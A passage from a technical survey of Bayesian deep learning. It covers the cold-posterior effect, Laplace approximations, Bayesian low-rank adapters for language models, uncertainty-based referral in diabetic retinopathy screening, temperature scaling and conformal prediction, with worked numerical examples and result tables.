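p^(1/T) = [p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)] × Σ p^(1/T)

with the sums running over the classes. The first factor is a valid likelihood. The second does not depend on which label was observed, so it can join the prior. At T = 0.1 it is 0.35 for a network that gives its preferred class 0.9 and 0.90 for one that gives it 0.99, so the new prior favours networks that are confident about the training images. In Aitchison's account, the same factor is the probability that ten labellers agree.

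Wenzel and colleagues had rejected Wilson and Izmailov's earlier attempt to account for cooling by changing the likelihood alone. Moving the second factor into the prior avoids that problem, but makes the prior depend on the training inputs and on a temperature that users usually choose by validation. The equivalence also covers only the distribution over weights. The new model would predict with a sharpened version of p, but in practice people still predict with the original. Finding underfitting also doesn't show which part of the model is responsible for it.

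### Approximate inference

A sampler that spreads its samples too widely can also make cooling look necessary, when cooling is only cancelling the sampler's error. In the earlier example of a single weight measured by 100 readings, batch noise and large steps gave a standard deviation of 0.148 instead of the correct 0.100. Setting T = 0, which turns off the injected noise, would reduce it to 0.105, because the batch noise and large steps produce that much spread on their own.

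Noci and colleagues doubt that this explains the 2020 result on CIFAR-10, because the same sampler shows no cold-posterior effect without data augmentation. The effect also occurs in the exact regression example, which has no sampling error. But neither argument applies to cruder approximations. Odgers and colleagues have shown that mean-field inference can make predictions too uncertain on familiar inputs, and cooling can offset this.

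Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven inference methods on handwritten digits, photographs of clothing and CIFAR-10. The methods were two mean-field methods (Bayes by Backprop and IVON), a Laplace approximation, and four repulsive ensembles, two acting on the networks' weights and two on their outputs. Where the method allowed it, they repeated each test with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, the last two with heavy tails. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 10⁻⁷ and left out data augmentation so that it would not confound the results.

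The accuracy curves for the four priors nearly coincided, whereas the inference methods differed greatly:

- Bayes by Backprop and IVON showed a pronounced cold-posterior effect and had the weakest overall results, even at their best temperatures.
- The Laplace approximation gave mixed results, with good likelihoods but poor calibration.
- Networks that repelled one another in their weights were nearly insensitive to temperature.
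- Networks that repelled one another in their outputs were somewhat more sensitive. Both kinds of repulsive method often matched or beat ordinary training.

The mean-field results show that a cold-posterior effect can arise without augmentation when the approximation is crude. They are weaker evidence about priors. In Fortuin's earlier work, heavy tails mattered under stochastic-gradient sampling but hardly at all under mean-field inference, so a crude approximation may hide differences between priors that the true posterior would show. Cheng and colleagues also held the width of each prior fixed and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture.

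For each combination, the group tried only 8 to 18 settings of the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size. They kept the setting with the best validation accuracy, which need not give the best probabilities. IVON had beaten ordinary training on ImageNet in its developers' experiments, so its poor results here may partly reflect the limited tuning. The group recommends choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, before working on the choice between simple priors.

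### Repair or warning

The evidence now rules out a single cause for the cold-posterior effect. Noci and colleagues produced it separately with artificial curation, data augmentation and small training sets, and they do not expect a simple fix. Overestimating the noise is enough to produce the effect in regression with exact inference, and the mean-field results suggest that the approximation also contributes. None of these causes is present in every case. In a 2023 review, Arbel and colleagues still considered the effect incompletely explained, and later work has added causes without showing how much each contributes in a given network.

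Kapoor and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the HMC study, see cooling as a reasonable way to correct for a wrong model. No model of real photographs is exactly right, so they see no reason to expect T = 1 to be best, or to worry when it isn't. Cooling became unnecessary when they used their own likelihood with a realistic level of noise, which supports this view. On this view, the effect resembles the disappointing result in MacKay's robot arm problem, which led to a better prior.

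The other reading is that the Bayesian approach is unreliable for these networks. It was appealing because the prior and the data would determine how confident a prediction should be. Much of that appeal is lost if users have to tune the temperature on held-out data, and a temperature that suits familiar data may not suit shifted data. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's outputs in a similar way, had that weakness in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Very low temperatures also remove most of the uncertainty about the weights around each peak, leaving something close to a deep ensemble.

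T = 1 does not always do better under distribution shift, though. On noisy handwritten digits, HMC fell well behind ordinary training at T = 1 but kept up with it at T = 0.001. A model can need cooling for an understandable reason and still give unreliable confidence estimates until someone finds that reason. Aitchison, whose theory gives the strongest justification for cooling, also warns that if a network needs a great deal of it, the prior or the inference may be faulty, and that fault would have to be fixed to get accurate uncertainty estimates.

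## Laplace approximations and language models, from 2018

Variational training and sampling need a training run designed for them. MacKay's Laplace approximation only adds a Gaussian around the MAP estimate that ordinary training with weight decay already finds. It was hard to apply to deep networks because the Hessian A has an entry for every pair of weights. In 2018 Ritter, Botev and Barber, in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, replaced A with a compact description of the curvature. Later researchers further reduced the computing resources the method needed, until they could apply it to language models with billions of weights.

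### Factored curvature

Ritter and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of A by a Kronecker product:

A_layer ≈ Q ⊗ R

Q describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and R describes how sharply the loss curves as the layer's outputs change. The block's entry for any two weights is an entry of Q times an entry of R. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while Q and R have a million each. Inverting the block also takes much less computation, because its inverse equals Q⁻¹ ⊗ R⁻¹.

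The factored Laplace approximation keeps the correlations between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. In tests against dropout and a diagonal Laplace approximation, it gave better uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data and was more robust to simple adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors.

The factors usually describe the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian itself. For a target t, an output f and noise precision β, the Hessian of the squared error (β/2)(f − t)² is

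β ∇f ∇fᵀ + β(f − t) ∇²f

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first term. The second term requires second derivatives of the network and can make the curvature negative in some directions, which is impossible for a Gaussian. Dropping the second term changes nothing if the network fits every target exactly or its output is linear in the weights.

### Linearised prediction

Networks with weights drawn from this Gaussian often fitted the data badly. A network with two weights in sequence, y = abx, shows why. Suppose 100 readings at x = 1 average 1.01, the noise variance is 1, and each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The MAP estimates are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. At either estimate, the Gauss-Newton matrix, with the prior included, has 101 on its diagonal and 100 off it. The Gaussian's variance is therefore 1/201 in the direction where both weights rise together, but 1, the same as the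 prior's, in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

A draw that moves a distance d in the second direction gives the product

(1 + d/√2)(1 − d/√2) = 1 − d²/2

Since d² averages 1, the predictions at x = 1 average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The exact posterior gives about 1.00 ± 0.10.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, explain the mismatch. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of a different model, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around the MAP estimate. The Gaussian describes uncertainty in this linearised model, so predictions should come from it too. In the example, the linearised output at x = 1 is a + b − 1, giving 1.00 ± 0.10, which agrees with the exact posterior. On several classification data sets, linearised prediction did much better than the original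 kind of prediction and at least as well as the MAP network or mean-field inference.

### The last layer or a subnetwork

Another way to save computation is to give only some of the weights a distribution. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) infers a distribution over the weights of a subnetwork and holds all the other weights at their MAP values. This makes it possible to keep every correlation within the subnetwork. The method selects the subnetwork so that the resulting distribution stays as close as possible to one over the full network.

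The most common choice is the last layer. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, this layer has 5,130 of the 11 million weights. Its output is linear in those weights, so neither the Gauss-Newton matrix nor the linearised prediction introduces any error.

Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that even a Laplace approximation over only the last layer corrects a known fault of networks with rectified linear units, which become almost certain about inputs far from the training data. At large distances from the data, doubling the distance roughly doubles both the logit a and its standard deviation s, so MacKay's moderated logit, a/√(1 + πs²/8), levels off. If a is 1.5 times s, the limit is about 2.4, a probability of 0.92.

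### What *Laplace Redux* found

In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) released a software library for these variants and compared them on MNIST, photographs of clothing and CIFAR-10. Kronecker factors did much better than a diagonal approximation. For a network that was already trained, a distribution over only the last layer's weights usually did better than one over all the weights, because it underfitted less. They made the last-layer version with Kronecker factors the library's default.

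The next table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on several sets of unfamiliar images, where lower confidence is better. The shift-robust version of Laplace also covers the last layer, but it keeps all the correlations between that layer's weights and estimates curvature from the training labels.

| Method | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
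| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |
| Mean-field inference | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Cyclical sampler | 69.4% | 0.906 |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, shift-robust | 55.7% | 0.924 |

The Laplace approximation reduced confidence considerably but hardly improved how well unfamiliar images were ranked above familiar ones. On MNIST, its AUROC was slightly lower than the single network's. It is therefore more useful for making probabilities less extreme than for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which the ensemble did better.

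The main attraction of the Laplace approximation was that it took almost no longer than a single network, whereas ensembles, mean-field inference and sampling took two to five times as long. Daxberger and colleagues also tested it on five realistic distribution shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. Laplace was much better calibrated than the single network and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling.

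### The evidence as a training signal

The Laplace approximation also estimates the evidence, which most other approximations do not. In 2021 Alexander Immer and colleagues used this to revive MacKay's procedure for deep networks, tuning settings such as the prior variance during training without validation data. In the *Laplace Redux* experiments, the procedure worked reliably only with a distribution over all the weights. It improved results on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, where good settings were less well known, but with augmentation it only matched networks that people had already tuned.

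In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues argued that the evidence can rank models wrongly, and found cases where architectures with higher evidence generalised worse. The evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas users want to know how well the trained model will predict new data.

Suppose two models estimate a number from ten readings that average 3, each with noise variance 1. Both priors have mean zero, but the prior variance is a million in model A and 1 in model B. The evidence for B is 16 times that for A, because A's prior spreads its probability over a much wider range. Yet A estimates the number at 3.00 and B at 2.73, so A predicts better if the true value is 3.

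Lotfi and colleagues proposed a conditional evidence, the probability of the later data given the earlier data. If only the first reading counts as earlier data, the ranking reverses and A leads by a factor of 4.7.

MacKay had already said that evidence and test error measure different things, so the objection mainly counts against substituting one for the other. The two are also more closely related than the example suggests. Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes proved in 2020 that the log evidence is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set. This includes sets that leave almost nothing to train on, which is where a vague prior does badly. Conditional evidence removes those cases, but it requires splitting the data, which makes it similar to ordinary validation. Using the evidence to adjust a few continuous settings of one network is safer than using it to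 choose between architectures, especially since the Laplace estimate has errors of its own.

### Flat directions and singular models

A deeper objection comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. In a classical statistical model, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, provided that different parameter values give different predictions, at least near the best fit. Deep networks break this condition because their weights can move in some directions without changing the function the network computes.

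In y = abx, every pair with ab = 1 gives the same function. These pairs form a curve, and more data narrow the posterior around the curve but do not shorten it along the curve. With the 100 readings above, the exact posterior density at a = 2, b = ½ is about a third of its value at a = b = 1. Under the Gaussian, the ratio is 1/500,000. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark use a toy network to make the related point that a standard approximation assigns several different densities to a single function.

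Linearised prediction made the Gaussian usable in the earlier example, but it fails if the readings average exactly zero. The MAP estimate is then a = b = 0, where changing either weight alone has no effect on the output. The data add nothing to the Hessian there, so the Gaussian equals the prior however many readings there are. With weights drawn from this Gaussian, the original network's output at x = 1 has a standard deviation of 1. The linearised network's output has a standard deviation of zero, which means complete certainty. Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation is 0.08 after 100 readings and keeps shrinking with more.

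Watanabe's theory replaces the number of weights with a learning coefficient λ. For N data points, the log evidence is approximately the best log-likelihood minus λ ln N. An ordinary model with k parameters has λ = k/2. The model y = abx has two parameters, a and b, but the data determine only their product, so λ is ½ instead of 1. MacKay's count of well-determined parameters, γ, agrees with this at a = b = 1, where it is about 1. At a = b = 0, γ is zero, although the data determine the product there too.

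Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, but sampling can estimate it near a trained solution w*. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator in 2023 that uses stochastic-gradient sampling at the warm temperature T = ln N, with a penalty that keeps the chain near w*:

λ ≈ (N / ln N) (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Each direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to this estimate, and a flat direction adds nothing. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied it to small language models in 2024. During training, the estimate changed in stages that coincided with the models learning new skills, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. This kind of sampling is meant to measure a network's complexity, not to improve its predictions.

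### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task by further training. Edward Hu and colleagues made this much cheaper in 2021 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full correction has 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, B and A together have only 65,536 entries. Across the whole model, a Bayesian method then needs a distribution over a few million adapter weights instead of billions. That distribution represents only uncertainty about what the model learned from the fine-tuning data, because the pretrained weights stay fixed.

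An adapter is a matrix version of y = abx, since doubling B and halving A leaves the correction unchanged. The main methods deal with this differently:

- Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues published in 2024, fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around a trained adapter and predicts with the linearised model.
- BLoB, from Yibin Wang and colleagues in the same year, applies Bayes by Backprop to A and learns a single value for B, which removes the freedom to rescale the two.
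- ScalaBL, from 2025, puts a distribution over only as many numbers as the adapter's rank and uses A and B to expand them into full weights.
- Training-free Bayesianization, also from 2025, adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter, as much as it can without hurting performance on a reference data set.

Other groups have trained adapters with IVON, or put distributions over the adapters of reward models, which score a language model's answers.

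### Sampling part of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, sampled the weights of Llama 3's last attention layer without a low-rank restriction and froze the rest of the model. That layer has 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights. They ran ten chains of stochastic-gradient HMC in parallel on science textbooks and took the final weights from each.

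The test used 100 scientific statements with the last word removed, in English and in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. An uncertainty score should be higher for the Samoan versions.

| Model | Score | AUROC | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, not fine-tuned | Total uncertainty | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total uncertainty | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten parallel chains | Total uncertainty | 0.90 | 4.40 |
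| Ten parallel chains | Epistemic uncertainty | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| One long chain | Total uncertainty | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| One long chain | Epistemic uncertainty | 0.17 | 4.28 |

Two-thirds of the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 came from averaging ten networks, and the rest came from looking only at their disagreement. However, the loss on English was somewhat higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The single chain's AUROC of 0.17 is far worse than chance, which means its networks usually disagreed less about Samoan than about English. Duffield and colleagues suggest that this chain stayed near one peak and collected almost identical networks.

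The comparison leaves out a plain ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks, so it doesn't show how much the sampling noise contributed. Duffield and colleagues note that this noise becomes very small with large data sets, so parallel chains then differ little from a deep ensemble. Distinguishing Samoan from English is also easier than recognising an English question that the model can't answer.

They also used a Laplace approximation to reduce forgetting, in an amended version of elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method. The Gaussian fitted after one task becomes the prior for the next, so it penalises changes to weights that the earlier task determined. When Llama 2 learned one book after another through an adapter with 200,000 weights, this method kept the loss low on the early books, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning the model forgot them. Ritter, Botev and Barber had applied the same idea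 with Kronecker factors in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018).

### Results from 2026

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) draw a small random matrix for each of A and B and expand it into the full factor. A learned transformation lets the distribution take non-Gaussian shapes. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The figures below are averages over the six sets.

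| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.6% | 0.173 | 1.31 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |

The 84% reduction in calibration error that Lin and colleagues report is their best single result against an ordinary adapter. On average, the three Bayesian adapters perform similarly, and temperature scaling achieves most of the same improvement with one extra parameter.

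The differences were larger on mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning. The models were Qwen2.5, with 14 billion weights, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. In this table, ECE and NLL are for the written reasoning, and accuracy is for the final answer.

| Method | 14B accuracy | 14B ECE | 14B NLL | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B NLL |
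|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 0.122 | 2.17 | 61.8% | 0.090 | 1.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9% | 0.107 | 1.96 | 61.7% | 0.089 | 1.02 |
| Laplace | 49.8% | 0.071 | 0.81 | 61.8% | 0.071 | 0.90 |
| BLoB | 47.2% | 0.084 | 1.21 | 60.4% | 0.072 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 0.058 | 0.51 | 61.9% | 0.063 | 0.72 |

Temperature scaling helped little here, so the Bayesian methods made improvements that a single adjustment of confidence could not. Bayesian-LoRA took 1.2 times as long to train as an ordinary adapter and, with four draws, 2.8 times as long to make predictions.

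Calibration under distribution shift remained a problem. Lin and colleagues trained on elementary science questions and tested on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The average calibration error was 0.36 for the ordinary adapter, 0.18 for temperature scaling, 0.17 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.15 for Bayesian-LoRA. Even with Bayesian-LoRA, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average.

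Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, question the usual benchmarks, because fine-tuning barely helps a modern model on many of them. On one set of science questions it raised accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8%, which leaves little uncertainty for an adapter to represent. With Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and training-free Bayesianization at every size. On a common-sense task with training sets of several sizes, the Bayesian methods gave better probabilities when data were scarce, but the results of all methods converged as the training set grew.

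Samplawski and colleagues also added noise to medical scans. Ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, but most Bayesian adapters became less certain, as did temperature-scaled ones. Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than the other methods as models grew, and the sampling methods needed ten passes per prediction. They conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

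Two other 2026 methods try to make the distribution less demanding to compute. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns probabilities only for whether each component of an adapter is switched on. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) add noise whose size depends on the input, and report better accuracy and good calibration. When their model predicted an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty estimates tracked its errors more closely than those from an ensemble of adapters did.

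### Whether weight uncertainty matters in open-ended text

In a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on accuracy in large image and language tasks. They say it has neglected uncertainty, scientific data, continual learning and active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. The adapter results fit this argument fairly well. When Samplawski and colleagues let models request ten labels at a time, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better likelihood than the ordinary adapters. Their own method, ScalaBL, did especially well.

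In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer propose concentrating on models, including adapters, with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of uncertain weights. They think only crude approximations are feasible for models with billions of them.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with one correct answer. In open-ended text many answers are acceptable, so a model can be sure of the fact and still have high total uncertainty because it spreads its probability over dozens of phrasings. Duffield and colleagues see this as an argument for the Bayesian split, because networks that all spread their probability over the same phrasings have no epistemic uncertainty.

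But networks can also differ in phrasing. Suppose one gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "It is Paris" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The epistemic part is 0.53 bits, although both networks put all their probability on the same answer. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy, which gives zero here. Their method works with repeated answers from a single network and needs no distribution over the weights.

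A single network that has confidently learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time, and grouping its answers by meaning can't detect the error. Disagreement between networks could reveal it if they had learned different things. But adapters on one frozen model share everything it learned in pretraining, so they are likely to share its errors.

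## Bayesian uncertainty in safety-relevant tasks

A hospital might let software clear a scan without a doctor if the software is confident enough. This works only if the software's uncertainty is higher on the scans it gets wrong. A driving system might slow down when the camera image looks unfamiliar, which requires uncertainty to rise on data unlike the training data. A company training a language model against a learned objective might discard answers whose scores it cannot trust. For this, uncertainty must rise wherever the objective is wrong, including on the answers that training pushes the model toward.

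Some decisions also depend on the exact probability. Suppose that missing a disease is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary examination. If a patient has the disease with probability p, an examination is worthwhile when 50p > 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A system that estimates a 1% risk for patients whose true risk is 4% sends home people who should be examined, yet its calibration error is only 0.03 even if it underestimates every patient's risk this way.

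### Referring uncertain retinal scans

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness if untreated. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, but many have too few specialists to read the images. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested whether Monte Carlo dropout could be used to select images for a doctor to review. They trained a network on 35,126 photographs from a public competition and tested it on 53,576 others. They ranked the test images by the spread of the network's predictions across dropout passes, set aside the most uncertain ones and scored the network on the rest.

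AUROC measured how well the network ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. For moderate or worse disease, it was 0.927 with no referrals, 0.947 with 20% of images referred and 0.956 with 30%. On Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, referring 30% of images raised it from 0.955 to 0.978.

The referrals also made clinical sense. Some patients had one healthy and one diseased eye, so their overall diagnosis was ambiguous. At one threshold, their images made up nearly 20% of the images referred and about 8% of those kept.

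When Leibig and colleagues switched dropout off and used the network's ordinary confidence, referral helped less. For mild disease, it was worse than referring images at random until the referral rate reached about 30%. They concluded that the task needed Bayesian methods. However, another network in the study, which used images of both eyes of each patient, reached 0.947 with no referrals, so a better classifier helped as much as referring a fifth of the images.

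Dropout was less effective at detecting unfamiliar input. Its uncertainty estimates did not clearly distinguish everyday ImageNet photographs from the competition's retinal images, many of which also had uncertain predictions. A method that needs no distribution over the weights distinguished them much better. In this method, a separate network learned to compress and reconstruct the classifier's internal features, and its reconstruction error was higher on the everyday photographs.

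### A different country and camera

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended the test to twelve methods and two kinds of distribution shift. They tried more than 400 configurations and trained each method at least six times. They trained the networks on American images to detect moderate or worse retinopathy.

In one test, Band and colleagues left severe cases out of the training data and used them for testing. Accuracy rose as the networks referred more of their uncertain cases. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy with about half the images referred, while an ordinary network needed to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Several variational methods did worse than the ordinary network.

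The other test used 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment and from a different population. The table gives the AUROC on all images and on the 30% that each method was most certain about. The deep ensemble had three members.

| Method | US, all images | US, most certain 30% | India, all images | India, most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.554 |
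| Mean-field inference | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.674 |

Every method had a higher AUROC on the full set of Indian images than on the American ones. But for most methods, referring the uncertain cases made the score much worse, so the AUROC on the full set was not enough to show that the networks still worked well after the change.

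The problem looks less severe when measured by accuracy. The deep ensemble's accuracy rose from 87.5% on all Indian images to 90.1% on the most certain 30%, so its uncertainty was of some use. The two measures can diverge if a network keeps almost only images it considers healthy. If 100 of 1,000 such images show disease, accuracy is 90%, but the disease scores may hardly distinguish those 100 from the others. Referral should protect the patients in those 100 images. On American images, the ensemble was wrong about 2.1% of its most certain 30%, compared with 9.9% on Indian images.

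Mean-field inference was among the weakest methods on home data but held up best on data from abroad. It had also held up best on heavily shifted handwritten digits in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. A clinic that chose its method using home data would have picked dropout. Leibig's results on Messidor show that a new collection doesn't always cause this failure, so each new site needs its own test.

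### Simple confidence scores in 2026

Several 2026 studies compared Bayesian scores with the confidence of a single network. The largest, *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), used more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 collections, covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. In all nine combinations of disease and model, a single network's highest class probability ranked its errors better than the spread of predictions from a five-member ensemble did. In one glaucoma test, a user who accepted a 5% error rate could automate 43.7% of cases with the single network and 17.5% with the ensemble's spread. Averaging predictions over 20 randomly altered copies of each image and using their spread raised the share to 60.8%, but it made error ranking worse for diabetic retinopathy. No method could automate more than 6% of retinopathy cases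 at that error rate.

This is weak evidence against full deep ensembles. Jebeli and colleagues trained only the final layer five times, on features from one frozen network, so the members shared every other layer. The spread also leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, so it is zero if all five members give a probability of 0.5.

For macular degeneration, the calibration error was 0.257 for one of the single networks and 0.270 for its ensemble. Averaging didn't help because all members were trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which distorts their probabilities in the same direction.

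Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, also trained small final layers on frozen features. On one collection, the ordinary layer missed 17 of 154 diseased eyes and raised 27 false alarms, while a Bayesian layer chosen for its sensitivity missed 6 and raised 33. Lowering an ordinary network's decision threshold produces the same kind of trade-off, so Mardhani doesn't credit Bayesian inference for the fewer missed cases. On a second, harder collection, a threshold low enough to catch every diseased eye also flagged 928 of 1,034 healthy ones.

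Referral helped considerably on the first collection, where a layer that accounts for an input's distance from the training data referred 73 of 366 cases and missed no disease in the rest. The same layer failed on the second collection, where it missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes before any referral. After it referred the fifth of cases with the highest uncertainty, it still missed 519 diseased eyes among the rest.

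*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compares five methods of estimating uncertainty on images of skin lesions. The methods gave high uncertainty to largely the same images, with correlations between their scores of 0.54 to 0.91. The choice of method mattered more for calibration, where deep ensembles were best. All the test images were similar to those used in training.

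The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues tests 23 methods on everyday photographs. In the table, the error-ranking score is a method's average accuracy on the images it keeps as it rejects more and more of the uncertain ones. The other columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, either similar to the training classes or very different from them.

| Method | Error ranking, ImageNet | Similar unfamiliar, ImageNet | Very different, ImageNet | Very different, CIFAR-10 |
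|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.928 |

The ensemble's advantage in ranking errors was less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, it was also hardly better than the single network at detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training classes, which are probably more common in practice than very different ones. The result depended on the formula for epistemic uncertainty. One alternative formula gives zero whenever all members predict the same class, and using it lowered the ensemble's AUROC on one set of images from 0.825 to 0.762. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles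 for users who need one method for every task.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks were more accurate than earlier ones but worse calibrated, and that depth, width, weight decay and batch normalisation all affected calibration. To correct this, they divided every logit by a single number, T, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. T changes the outputs of a trained network, unlike the temperature of a cold posterior, which changes the distribution over weights.

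Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a logit of 3 in each of 100 held-out cases, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95, but only 80 of its answers are right. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to a logit of 1.39, so the temperature T that minimizes the negative log-likelihood is 3/1.39 = 2.16. Dividing the logits by T lowers the average negative log-likelihood from 0.65 to 0.50. If the network is then used in a clinic where it produces the same logits but is right only 65% of the time, its scaled confidence is still 0.80.

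Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. The temperature T that best fits the held-out data also can't do worse on those data than no scaling, since T = 1 is among the options. But the model's confidence can still be wrong for a subgroup that needs a different correction, or for a user whose data have changed.

With two classes, scaling also preserves the order of cases by confidence, so it can't improve referral. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose one image has a single competing class, with a logit 1 below the top class's, and another has 100 competing classes, each with a logit 6 below. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.80. At T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.17, so a referral system would send the second image to a person before the first. This may be why scaling slightly worsened error ranking on ImageNet while improving the detection of unfamiliar images.

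In Mardhani's study, all the final layers used the same stored features, so temperature scaling and the Bayesian layers required similar compute. On the first collection, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.019, while the best Bayesian layer reached 0.022. This matches the finding that, for language-model adapters, temperature scaling often achieves most of the improvement that Bayesian methods do.

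Few medical studies measure calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 19 reported calibration. The median calibration error was 0.08 on data like the training set and 0.17 under distribution shift. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, reduced the error by a median of 56%.

### Conformal prediction

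Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a probability. The usual version has three steps:

1. Choose an error rate, such as 10%, and set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Sort the scores from low to high and take number (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
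3. For a new case, return every class whose score is no higher than that value.

With 19 cases, the cutoff is the 18th score. If that score is 0.70, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. A new image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 therefore gets a set of two classes, and one with 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a single class.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The probability is therefore at least 18/20 that it falls among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, and for a finite number of cases. Bayesian credible sets have no such guarantee unless the prior and likelihood are right.

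However, the 90% coverage is an average over patients. If 90% of patients have an ordinary form of a disease and the sets cover 97% of them, coverage for the rest can be as low as 27% and the average will still be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

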